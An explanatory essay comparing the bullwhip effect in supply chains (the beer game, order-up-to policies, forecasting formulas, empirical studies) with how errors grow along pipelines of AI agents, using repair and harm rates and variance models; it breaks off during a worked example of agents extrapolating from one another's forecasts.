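# Do errors grow along chains of AI agents? Lessons from the bullwhip effect in supply chains

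## Supply chains and pipelines of AI agents

In a supply chain, each company buys from the next. A shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. In many of these chains, a small rise in customer purchases leads to a large swing in factory orders. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) had teams of four people run a simulated beer supply chain. Customer purchases rose from four cases a week to eight and stayed there, but factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32 cases a week before falling.

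Procter & Gamble executives saw the same thing when they traced demand for Pampers diapers along the supply chain, a case that opens MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and shop sales fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders fluctuated much more, and P&G's own orders to suppliers such as 3M fluctuated even more. The company called this the bullwhip effect. The term now covers any growth in the variability of orders from one stage (a single decision maker in the chain) to the next as they travel upstream, towards the factory. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) cites trade estimates that put the excess costs at 12.5% to 25%.

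AI agents now work in chains too. An agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a spreadsheet. In an agent pipeline, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and the point where it passes between them is called a handoff.

Suppose a city wants a report on its buses and sets up four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. The sources give ridership as 40 million trips last year and 42 million this year, but the researcher gets one digit wrong and records 52 million for this year. Working from the researcher's notes, the analyst calculates growth of 30% instead of 5%, assumes the same growth next year, and forecasts 67.6 million trips instead of 44.1 million. The writer copies the forecast and recommends buying more buses. The reviewer compares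 the draft with the analyst's table, finds that they match, and approves it. The researcher's error of 10 million trips has grown to 23.5 million in the forecast, although the three later agents all did roughly what the city had asked of them.

The example is invented, but it resembles the beer chain in that only the first stage has contact with the outside world. The shop sees customers and the researcher sees sources, while everybody else works from what a neighbour passed along. It is harder to say how much further the likeness goes, because several causes of the bullwhip effect involve warehouses and delivery times, which play no part in writing a report on buses.

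### Where the idea came from

Companies encountered the bullwhip effect long before it had a name. *On Bullwhip in Supply Chains* (Geary, Disney and Towill, 2006) describes a successful effort by Procter & Gamble to reduce it in 1919. The paper also quotes Mitchell's 1923 description of retailers who order 100 units of a scarce article when they want 90.

The systematic study began with a factory in Kentucky. In 1956 and 1957, managers at General Electric were puzzled by their household appliance plant, which would run three shifts seven days a week and then, two or three years later, lay off half its workers. They blamed the business cycle. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had come to management from engineering (MIT, 1961), told Martinez-Moyano, Rahn and Spencer in *The Beer Game* that he found this "not entirely persuasive". In a notebook, he made columns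 for employees, production rate, backlog and inventory, with a line for each week, and used each week's figures to decide the next week's change in production. The swings appeared even when he held market demand constant.

Forrester published a fuller model in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 and expanded it in his book *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. The model has a retailer, a distributor and a factory, and he tested it with a sudden 10% rise in retail sales. Orders and stocks oscillated, and the swings grew larger towards the factory and arrived there later. He concluded that ordinary manufacturing and distribution practices can generate disturbances "which are often blamed on conditions outside the company", a passage Sterman (2015) quotes at the start of *Booms, Busts, and Beer*.

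Two later papers shaped the field. Sterman (1989), the journal version of the beer experiment, attributed much of the bullwhip effect to the players' reasoning, especially their habit of losing track of beer they had ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues replied in 1997 that companies can produce the effect without making any mistakes, and named four causes.

### The beer game

Forrester's notebook exercise became a classroom simulation at MIT's summer session of 1958. The simulation gained a fourth stage in 1960, and its product became beer in 1973. Four people play the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory of one brewery, using pennies as cases of beer and paper slips as orders. Each week, players take in the beer that has arrived, ship what their downstream neighbour has ordered, and carry any shortfall forward as backlog. The retailer's customer orders come from a deck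 of cards. The players' only decision each week is how many cases to order from their upstream neighbour. The factory orders from its own brewing line, which has no capacity limit.

Order slips take time to reach the supplier, and beer takes time to come back. Sterman gives the shortest possible wait as three weeks in one passage and four in another. If the supplier has run out, the wait lasts until the supplier restocks. Each case in stock costs the player $0.50 a week, and each case of backlogged orders costs $1.00.

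The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each player puts a dollar in a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost. The organisers say the game will last 50 weeks but stop it after about 36, so that players don't run down their stock for the ending. The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock, four in each delay, and customers buying four a week. In week 5, customers start buying eight a week. This is the only change from outside the chain, so the players themselves must have produced any swing beyond it.

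Researchers have recently replaced the human players with language models. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, assign one agent to each of the four roles. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, do the same but change two important rules. Customer demand each period is a random whole number from 0 to 8, drawn from a known, fixed distribution, so the agents have little reason to forecast from recent orders. Each agent also minimises its own cost, whereas Sterman's players shared a team total.

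### The order-up-to policy and the four causes

A player needs some rule for choosing the order. The standard one in inventory theory is the order-up-to policy. The player sets a target and each week orders whatever is missing from it:

order = target − (stock on hand − backlog + supply line)

The supply line is everything that the player has ordered and not yet received. Take a retailer with a lead time of four weeks (the time between placing an order and receiving the goods) and a wholesaler who never runs out. In balance this retailer has 12 cases in stock and, just after ordering, four weeks' worth of orders on the way, or 16 cases. The target is therefore 28. Here is what the rule does when demand doubles in week 5, with backlog as negative stock:

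| Week | Customers buy | Delivery arrives | Stock after sales | Supply line before ordering | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 24 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | −4 | 24 | 8 |

The orders repeat what customers bought. If the other three players followed the same rule, an order for eight cases would reach the factory as an order for eight cases, a little late, and there would be no bullwhip effect.

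The retailer, though, now has a permanent backlog of four cases. Its target of 28 was enough for four weeks of the old demand but is too low for the new. To get back to 12 cases in stock, the retailer needs a target of 44, and if it makes that change in week 5, it orders 24 cases that week. A rise of four cases in demand has therefore raised the order by twenty. No one has made a mistake, since the retailer correctly believed that demand had risen for good and ordered accordingly. But the wholesaler sees only the order for 24 cases and can't tell how much of it is lasting demand and how much is a one-off adjustment.

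Lee and colleagues start from the version with a fixed target. They give four conditions under which a fixed target is the best policy and orders vary exactly as much as demand: the buyer does not use past demand to forecast, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed lead time, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price stays the same. Relaxing the conditions one at a time gives the four causes of the bullwhip effect. The first is forecast updating, as in the jump from 28 to 44. The second is batching, because a fixed cost per order makes it cheaper to order seldom and in bulk. The third is rationing, because a buyer who expects to receive only a share of its order when supply is limited will ask for more. The fourth is price changes, which lead buyers to stock up when goods are cheap and then stop ordering while they use up the surplus.

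The beer game leaves out most of this, because ordering is free, beer has no price, and no two buyers compete for one supplier's stock. That leaves forecast updating and human error, and the two camps disagree about how much each contributes. Lee and colleagues grant, from their own experience of the game, that players forget beer already on order. They add that people who know nothing about the pattern of demand are right to treat a large order as new information about it. Sterman replies that amplification also appears in experiments where no operational factor could make it rational.

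The dispute matters for remedies, and I think it matters more for AI agents than for people, a comparison the sources on supply chains had no reason to make.

If the players' reasoning is at fault, education helps, and using a more capable model as the player should help too. But if a flawless reasoner in the same position would also order 24 cases, a better model changes little, and the solution is to change the information, delays and incentives around the player.

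### What a chain of agents passes on

Companies in a supply chain pass on orders. AI agents may pass on orders, numerical forecasts, or text and subtasks, and distortion means something different in each case.

An order is a decision about quantity, so it cannot be true or false. One can only compare how much a series of orders varies with how much the underlying demand varies. An order requests goods and also gives the supplier evidence about demand. In the basic versions of the games run by Long and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, agents pass on only orders.

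A forecast estimates a quantity that nobody has observed yet, and its error can be measured later. Suppose a sales agent forecasts 1,000 units, a planning agent adds 10% for safety, and a purchasing agent, unaware of the first margin, adds another 10%. The company then buys 1,210 units, with a total margin of 21% that no single agent chose.

Text is the broadest category, covering findings, summaries, computer code and the instructions one agent gives another for a subtask. A sentence can be false from the moment an agent writes it, and a later agent with access to the source could check it. But the error in a false sentence often has no obvious size. The bus figure was off by 10 million trips, while the error in a summary that leaves out the words "in one small trial" is hard to quantify. Subtasks can also fail because the later agent perfectly carries out an instruction that the earlier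 agent got wrong. Real handoffs mix different kinds of content. The bus pipeline, for example, passed on a fact, then a forecast, then a recommendation.

Supply chains also have feedback, which the bus pipeline lacks. Orders recur, and each one affects later orders through stock. A distributor that orders too much in week 10 finds the surplus in its warehouse some weeks later and cuts its orders, often by too much, because the correction takes as long to show up as the mistake did. These delayed corrections make supply chains prone to oscillate. The bus pipeline runs once, from researcher to reviewer. The writer's draft does not affect what the researcher finds, and nothing accumulates between the agents. An error can grow over the three handoffs, as it did at the analyst, but it cannot oscillate.

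Feedback can also expose errors. The distributor who ordered too much beer finds out when it arrives, though by then the mistake has cost money. Without such feedback, the wrong ridership figure stays in the report unless an agent checks the source or a reader recognizes the error.

The AI versions of the beer game replace the human players with AI agents but keep the stock, the delays and the weekly repetition. Their results are therefore direct evidence of how agents behave in a supply chain, but much less direct evidence of how they behave in a pipeline that writes reports. Some pipelines are closer to a supply chain than others. A reviewer that returns drafts to the writer creates a loop, and a pipeline that runs every night and reads its own earlier reports accumulates them somewhat like stock, so later reports can repeat an earlier mistake.

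## How to tell whether a distortion grows

Writers on chains of agents use "amplification" to mean at least four different things, and the bus pipeline contains all of them. First, any of the four agents could have made a mistake, so each agent the city added brought another chance of failure. Second, the writer copied the wrong forecast into the draft, where the error stayed the same size. Third, the analyst made the error larger, turning 10 million trips into 23.5 million. Fourth, if the city orders buses based on the report, the same 23.5 million figure will cost far more to correct than it would have in the analyst's table.

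A stage's gain is the size of the distortion leaving it divided by the size of the distortion entering it. Strictly speaking, amplification is a gain above 1, and attenuation is a gain below 1. Only the analyst's step amplifies the distortion in this sense.

An error can also become harder to notice without growing. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), the probability that a false statement goes undetected rises from 24.6% to 89.3% over successive handoffs.

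Shortening a pipeline gives it fewer chances to fail, but doesn't stop an analyst's formula from doubling every error it receives.

### More stages, more chances to fail

Suppose ten agents work in sequence and each gets its step right 98% of the time. If a single failure spoils the result and the failures are independent, the pipeline succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly derives this figure from Lusser's law, an engineering rule that multiplies the reliabilities of components working in series. With three agents the probability of success is 94.1%, and with five it is 90.4%.

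The error rate rises about ninefold, from 2% for one agent to 18.3% for ten, because more agents can fail, not because any error grows. The tenth agent is as reliable as the first, and the same calculation would apply to ten machines that only pass finished parts along. The O'Reilly article is misleading when it describes each unchecked handoff as multiplying the probability of failure. The success rates multiply, while the failure rates roughly add up. Ten times 2% is 20%, and the true figure is slightly lower because some runs contain more than one failure.

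Independence is a strong assumption here. If every agent fails on the same hard tasks, the pipeline can succeed up to 98% of the time. If no two agents ever fail on the same run, it succeeds 80% of the time. An observed success rate of 85% is therefore possible even if the agents don't affect one another's reliability. A rate of 70% would be stronger evidence that they do, because at least one agent must then be succeeding less often in the pipeline than the 98% it managed alone. The most likely reason is the input it receives.

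The calculation also shows how much small changes matter over many stages. The O'Reilly article calculates that if a check at each handoff catches and corrects 90% of failures, the success rate is 99.8% per agent and 98.0% for a chain of ten.

### The gain of a stage

The gain is easy to calculate for numbers. The analyst's was 23.5 divided by 10, or 2.35. The writer and the reviewer passed the forecast on unchanged, so each had a gain of 1. The gain from the researcher's notes to the final report is the product of these three gains, 2.35.

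Even in this simple case, the agent's gain depends on the size of the error and the unit used to measure it. The analyst's forecast is the square of this year's ridership divided by last year's ridership. A very small error in this year's figure comes out 2.1 times as large, and the error of 10 million comes out 2.35 times as large. Measured as a percentage of the correct value, the 10 million error grew from 24% to 53%, a gain of 2.2.

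Real stages also add errors of their own. The simplest model that includes both effects is

error leaving = g × error entering + fresh error

where g is the gain. Suppose the fresh error averages zero and has nothing to do with the error that came in. Multiplying a quantity by g multiplies its variance by g², and the variances of unrelated quantities add. If V(k) is the variance of the error after k stages and s² is the variance of the fresh error at each stage, then

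V(k+1) = g²V(k) + s²

Starting from a perfect input, with s² = 1, three values of the gain give these variances:

| Stages | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 84.9 |

All three columns rise, including the one in which every stage shrinks what it receives by a fifth. So finding more error in later outputs than in earlier ones does not show that errors grow as they are passed along. The size of the increments does. At a gain of 0.8, the increments get smaller and the variance levels off at about 2.8. At a gain of 1, they stay the same. At a gain of 1.2, each increment is 44% larger than the one before, and the variance rises without limit.

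In practice the increments are hard to interpret, because the agents in a pipeline do different jobs and neither g nor s² stays constant. A more direct test is to run the pipeline many times on one task, with and without a known error inserted at one handoff, and compare the average outputs. Averaging is needed because results vary between runs even when the task is unchanged. Over five stages, an inserted error of 10 shrinks to 3.3 if the gain at each stage is 0.8 and grows to 24.9 if it is 1.2.

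In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to text. They measure how each agent responds to errors in its input, then use those measurements to predict how errors will affect the whole system. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. This is decent evidence that measuring each stage separately is worthwhile.

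The model also shows that the bullwhip ratio does not distinguish variation a stage amplifies from variation it adds. For a single stage, the ratio is the variance of the orders it places divided by the variance of the orders it receives, or g² + s²/V. Take a wholesaler with a gain of 0.8 who receives orders with a variance of 1 and adds fresh variation with a variance of 1. The ratio is 1.64, even though the wholesaler dampens every swing that comes in. Telling the wholesaler to react less to customers would not address the problem, which is the variation the wholesaler adds. The same ambiguity affects measures that compare the outputs of neighbouring agents, such as the relative propagation of hallucination scores in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026).

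The recursion holds only if the fresh errors are independent, and agents that run on the same language model may share its mistakes. If five agents with a gain of 1 all add the same error, with a variance of 1, the variance after five stages is 25 instead of 5. The recursion also misses constant bias, which doesn't affect variance. When the planning agent added a 10% margin to the sales forecast and the purchasing agent added another 10% to the result, the total margin was 21% every time, so its variance was zero.

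### Repair and harm

Many outputs are simply right or wrong, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question cannot become twice as wrong. What can grow is the share of answers that are wrong. Let r be the repair rate, the share of wrong inputs that an agent turns into right outputs, and h the harm rate, the share of right inputs that it turns into wrong ones. If a share p of the inputs is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is

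p(1 − r) + (1 − p)h

The error share stops changing when repairs equal harms, so pr = (1 − p)h. Solving for p gives a long-run share of h/(h + r).

With a harm rate of 2% and a repair rate of 18%, for example, the long-run share of wrong answers is 10%. After ten such agents, starting from perfect inputs, the share is 8.9%. Without any repair, it is 18.3% after ten agents and approaches 100% as the chain gets longer. This special case is Lusser's law.

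The long-run share also explains why the same agent can seem to improve accuracy in one case and reduce it in another. An agent with these rates returns 6% wrong outputs when 5% of its inputs are wrong, and 18% when 20% are wrong. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the result of a test that reports only whether accuracy rose or fell depends as much on the inputs as on the agent.

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured repair and harm in a three-agent pipeline. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tried eight ways of assigning GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to these roles. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

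For Claude as critic, Barrak gives a repair rate of 3.04% and a harm rate of 1.90%. Put straight into the formula, these would mean a long-run error share of 38%. But the percentages match counts from AGIEval, a set of 263 exam questions, with right and wrong inputs together in the denominator. The formula needs repairs as a share of wrong inputs only, and harms as a share of right ones. Barrak's accuracy figures make it possible to recover both:

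| Critic | Wrong inputs, repaired | Right inputs, harmed | r | h | h/(h + r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 of 85 | 2 of 704 | 25% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 41 of 134 | 7 of 655 | 31% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 of 68 | 10 of 458 | 24% | 2.2% | 8.5% |

The three critics repaired errors at fairly similar rates. They differed much more in how often they spoiled a correct answer, which accounts for most of the spread in the last column. The long-run shares are probably too optimistic because they are calculated as if later critics would repair errors at the same rate as the first, but the errors that survive one critic are likely to be the difficult ones.

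Over all eight pipelines, the planners got 17.9% of their AGIEval answers wrong, the executors 13.6% and the critics 10.8%, so the error share fell at both handoffs.

Barrak nevertheless concludes that errors compound in pipelines without structured handoffs, because accuracy was often much higher with them. On PythonIO, a set of programming questions, a pipeline with Claude in all three roles got 61% right without structured handoffs and 98% with them. Most of that gain cannot have come from the handoffs, because Claude got 54% right working alone but 96% as planner, before any other agent had worked on the answer. Something in the planner's instructions or answer format presumably explains the difference.

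The same arithmetic applies when one agent repeatedly revises the same work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops in which one component checks a plan and another repairs it. If each repair fixes 40% of the invalid plans and damages 2% of the valid ones, the share of valid plans settles at about 95% in the long run. If each repair instead damages 80% of the valid plans, the long-run share is only a third. Wu and colleagues measured damage rates as high as about 94%. Another round helps only while the share of valid plans is below its long-run level. On a deliberately difficult version of a mathematics test, a rule that estimated when to stop produced 60.6 percentage points more valid answers than five fixed rounds of repair, and used fewer than one round on average.

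An agent may also notice that something is wrong and replace one wrong answer with another. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined answers that models changed while debating with other agents or reviewing their own work. Depending on the model and the test, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a right answer, so most of the wrong new answers replaced other wrong answers, which counts as neither repair nor harm. That figure is hard to reconcile with the fall in a small Llama model's accuracy from 42% to 33% during debate. The model must have lost right answers, unless the drop came from answers that the scoring program could not read.

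### How many companies amplify

The beer game was designed to produce a bullwhip effect, and case studies are also biased toward showing it, since companies with erratic orders make more interesting cases. Two large studies looked for the effect across the American economy and came to different conclusions.

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) used monthly industry-level data from 1992 to 2006. It counted an industry as amplifying if the variance of the goods flowing into it exceeded that of its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Manufacturers also did not face much more volatile demand than retailers, which they would if swings grew all the way from the shop to the factory.

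*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) examined individual companies, using the quarterly accounts of 4,297 public companies between 1974 and 2008 (the abstract gives the number as 4,689). In about 65% of them, orders varied more than demand. On average, the variance of a company's orders exceeded the variance of its demand by 15.8%, a bullwhip ratio of 1.158, but the median excess was only 6.7%. The excess varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation almost three times the mean.

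Both studies found that wholesalers amplified and that retailers, on average, did not. Their results differ for manufacturers, whose orders had a variance 19.6% higher than that of demand in Bray and Mendelson's data. Cachon and colleagues also found little change over time, while Bray and Mendelson found that average amplification fell by a third after 1995 among the 492 companies with long enough records.

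### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies treat seasonal variation. A toy maker knows that Christmas is coming and can spread production over the year, so its orders vary less with the season than its sales do, but it may still overreact to unexpected changes in demand. In Cachon and colleagues' data, 39 of 75 industries amplified with seasonal variation included, and 61 did with it removed. Removing it also raised the average excess for Bray and Mendelson's companies from 15.8% to 19.6%.

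Aggregation, or adding many series into one, makes the seasonal effect stronger. Suppose a company's demand has a variance of 2, with 1 from the season and 1 from surprises. In its orders, the company halves the seasonal variance to 0.5 and doubles the variance from surprises to 2. Its bullwhip ratio is 2.5/2, or 1.25, but without the season it would be 2/1, or 2.

In an industry of 100 such companies, all with the same season, the combined seasonal swing is 100 times as large as one company's, so its variance is 10,000 times as large. The companies' surprises are unrelated and mostly cancel, so their combined variance is only 100 times as large. The industry's demand has a variance of 10,100 and its orders have a variance of 5,200, which gives a ratio of 0.51, although every company in the industry amplifies.

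Bray and Mendelson found this pattern when they combined their companies' data into broader and broader industries. The average excess fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally to −1.7%. This largely reconciles their findings with those of Cachon and colleagues.

Whether to remove seasonal variation from the figures depends on the purpose. A factory needs enough capacity for the Christmas peak even if everyone expects it, so seasonal swings matter for planning capacity. But an expected peak doesn't mislead anyone, so seasonally adjusted figures are better for judging whether information gets distorted on its way up the chain.

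Adding up orders over time can also hide the effect. If a shop sells about ten bottles a day and orders 70 every Monday, its daily orders jump between 0 and 70, but its weekly orders match its weekly sales. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* reports the same kind of masking in a manufacturer's weekly data for three product categories. Bray and Mendelson saw hardly any change when they switched from monthly to quarterly figures for whole industries, perhaps because most of the jumps from batching had already averaged out within the month.

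Neither of the two large studies had records of orders. Bray and Mendelson, for instance, used the cost of goods sold as demand and added the change in inventory to estimate what each company had brought in. If a shop orders 100 cases and its supplier has only 60, this method counts 60. Sales are an imperfect record of demand for a similar reason, because customers can't buy a product that is out of stock.

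Yao, Duan and Huo (2021), in *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, were able to compare the alternatives. They had seven months of daily records for 487 products in 71 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain, including the stores' orders to their distribution centre. They estimated the variance of demand from the sales records. Their average bullwhip ratios were:

| Variances compared | Daily data | Four-week totals |
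|---|---|---|
| Orders to sales | 20.64 | 9.95 |
| Shipments to sales | 13.60 | 2.73 |
| Orders to estimated demand | 7.70 | 0.66 |

The same set of stores can therefore have a ratio of 20 or no bullwhip effect at all, depending on how it is measured. The daily ratio of orders to demand is closest to the theory's definition, and at 7.70 it is still large. It is far above the 1.158 in Bray and Mendelson's accounts, which combine all of a company's products and a whole quarter's trade.

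Measuring one company, however accurately, does not show what happens between companies. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* (2016) uses 14,933 observations of American buyers paired with their own suppliers and estimates an average ratio of 1.90. If three successive stages each had that ratio, the variance would grow almost sevenfold. However, the pairs come from accounting rules that make companies name their major customers, so they represent suppliers that depend heavily on one buyer, and the statistical correction for this may be incomplete. *In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017) examines whether the variability within a stage arises in shipping, manufacturing or ordering.

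Aggregation sometimes reduces the distortion that reaches the next stage, rather than just hiding it in the measurement. The manager of the supermarket chain's distribution centre told Yao and colleagues that he knew about the bullwhip effect but had never worried about it. He had a point, because the centre receives the combined orders of 71 stores that order at different times, and many of the peaks and troughs cancel before they reach it. Similarly, when an agent averages five independent estimates, the next agent receives a better number. But averaging the scores of 500 separate test runs can hide errors that the agents still had to work with, because overestimates in some runs can cancel underestimates in others only after the runs are over.

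## Forecasts built on forecasts, and delay

Few companies know their true average demand. They estimate it from recent sales and revise the estimate as new sales come in, and this habit alone is enough to amplify orders. Suppose a retailer follows the order-up-to policy with a target of four weeks' average sales, and takes the average over the last four weeks. Customers buy four cases every week except week 5, when they buy eight:

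| Week | Customers buy | Four-week average | Target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

In week 5, the retailer orders eight cases to replace what customers bought, plus four more because the target has gone up from 16 to 20. In week 9, the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the retailer skips an order to use up the four extra cases. Because customers buy four more cases than usual in one week, the retailer's orders rise by eight cases and later fall to four below normal.

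If customers had kept buying eight cases a week, the retailer would have ordered 12 a week for four weeks before settling at eight. The 16 extra cases would have raised the stock to its new target. Averaging only spreads out the 16-case adjustment that the beer game retailer made all at once by ordering 24 cases in week 5.

The wholesaler sees the retailer's orders of 12, 4, 4, 4 and 0. It applies the same rule to them and orders 20 cases in week 5 and −12 in week 9, meaning it wants to send 12 cases back. The wholesaler has based its forecast on orders that already contained the retailer's forecast.

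### How much a sensible retailer amplifies

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated the bullwhip ratio for such a retailer, relative to customer demand, in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*. Let p be the number of periods in the average and L the lead time, where L = 1 means that goods ordered at the end of one period arrive at the start of the next. The target is L times the average.

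The derivation, which they give in a companion chapter called *The Bullwhip Effect*, is short. Each period, the retailer orders the latest demand plus the change in the target. The newest figure enters the average and the oldest leaves it, so the average changes by 1/p of the difference between them, and the target changes by L/p of that difference. Therefore

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier

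If demand in one period has nothing to do with demand in another, the variances add once the multipliers are squared:

bullwhip ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 4, the retailer orders 1.5 times the latest demand minus half the older figure, and the ratio is 2.5. With L = 4 and p = 4, as in the table, it orders twice the latest demand minus the older figure, and the ratio is 5. The ratio depends only on L/p. A retailer with L = 4 can bring it back to 2.5 by averaging over eight weeks, but will then take longer to notice a real change in demand.

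The formula is exact if the target is L times the average. It becomes a lower bound if the retailer also keeps a safety stock and adjusts it to the estimated variability of demand, because that estimate also fluctuates. For normally distributed demand, Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* gives an additional term of z²L/p², where z sets the size of the safety stock. At z = 2, this raises the bound from 5 to 6.

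The model assumes that the retailer can return surplus goods for free, since otherwise an order of −12 would make no sense. Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in simulations. The assumption that each week's demand is independent of the last matters more. If the correlation between one week's demand and the next is 0.9, the ratio falls from 5 to about 2.4, because the newest and oldest figures in the average are usually similar and replacing the oldest with the newest changes the target less.

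The result depends on the retailer re-estimating demand and on the target covering several periods of demand. If the target is fixed, the ratio is 1 however long the lead time, but if the target moves, the lead time multiplies every revision of the forecast. In the model, the true average never changes, so each revision is a reaction to noise, and a retailer who knew this would leave the target alone. Real retailers don't know whether their average demand is constant, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend that they stop forecasting.

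More elaborate forecasting can make orders more erratic. Exponential smoothing is a running average that gives the newest figure the most weight. When it is set to be exactly as accurate as the four-week average, it raises the ratio from 5 to 7.4. A retailer who also looks for a trend orders still more erratically, even if no trend exists, because the retailer must then estimate a second quantity from noisy data.

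When the next stage forecasts from these orders, the ratios multiply. Two stages that each have a ratio of 5 give a combined ratio of at least 25. In the example it is 33, because the retailer's high orders tend to lead to low ones four weeks later, and the wholesaler overreacts to both. Giving every stage the customer demand data slows this growth but does not stop it.

### The control engineers' account

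Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003) derived the same formulas using control engineering in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*. If demand rises and falls in a regular wave, the orders form a wave with the same frequency because the ordering rule is linear, but the order wave may be taller and shifted in time. The gain at that frequency is the height of the order wave divided by the height of the demand wave. Any record of demand is a sum of such waves, so someone who knows the gain at every frequency can calculate how much the rule will amplify any demand, whether random, seasonal or trending.

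Their main example is a retailer with L = 5 who uses exponential smoothing and gives the newest figure a weight of one ninth. The gain is above 1 at every frequency and peaks at 1.588. Variance scales with the square of the gain, so the retailer's bullwhip ratio can never exceed about 2.5. For independent random demand the ratio is 2.44, which matches the formula that Chen and colleagues derived statistically.

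Dejonckheere and colleagues then predicted the ratio for 30 real demand records from a consumer goods maker and compared the predictions with simulations of the same rule. The ratios lay between 2.0 and 2.5, and the average gap between prediction and simulation was 0.28%. This confirms the mathematics of the rule, but it doesn't show whether companies follow it.

The gain in this example is higher for fast fluctuations in demand than for slow ones. A company would want the opposite, because slow fluctuations are more likely to be real changes, while fast ones are mostly noise. Rules that correct only part of a shortfall each week can reverse the pattern.

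Dejonckheere and colleagues also claim that an order-up-to policy with forecasting always produces a bullwhip effect, whatever the forecasting method, but their results contain an exception. With a moving average, the gain is exactly 1 for any wave that fits a whole number of times into the averaging window. A shop that averages its sales over seven days does not overreact to busy Saturdays, because every window contains one Saturday.

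### Amplification without oscillation

After the single busy week, the retailer's orders rose once, fell once and returned to four. They did not oscillate, which would mean continuing to swing after the disturbance had passed.

Oscillation requires feedback that arrives so late that corrections continue after the problem is gone. The retailer has a feedback loop because its orders return as stock. But the order-up-to policy counts every case from the moment the retailer orders it, so a delivery never triggers another correction. Players who lose track of beer on order can keep ordering to fix a shortage that their earlier orders already cover.

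The simplest oscillating loop is a decision maker who removes half of an error at each step, but reads the error as it stood some steps ago:

new error = current error − 0.5 × old error

Starting from an error that has stood at 10 for a while, the reading's lag makes all the difference:

| Step | No lag | Lag of 2 steps | Lag of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
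| 4 | 0.6 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −5 | −20 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −22.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −15 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 0.0 | −3.1 | 25 |

With a lag of two steps, the corrections overshoot but the swings die out, while with a lag of five, the swings grow. In both cases, the error was already gone at step 2, but the decision maker kept correcting because that information had not arrived yet. For a lag of d steps, the error settles only if the share removed each time is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). This limit falls from 2 with no lag to 0.62 with a lag of two steps and 0.28 with a lag of five, so longer lags require smaller corrections.

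A pipeline that runs once, like the one for the bus report, has no loop and so cannot oscillate.

### Agents that extrapolate from one another's estimates

Agents can repeat the retailer's arithmetic even if they hold no inventory. The analyst in the bus pipeline assumed that ridership would grow next year at the same rate as this year. For small changes, that forecast is about twice this year's figure minus last year's. The retailer with L = 4 and p = 4 likewise ordered twice the latest figure minus an older one. The analyst's gain was about 2 because this year's ridership counts once as the current level and again as evidence of growth.

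Suppose a budgeting agent, like the wholesaler, makes a forecast from a forecast, extending the growth in the analyst's table by one more year. It projects 87.9 million trips, when correct notes would have led to 46.3 million, and the error grows from 23.5 million to 41.6 million.

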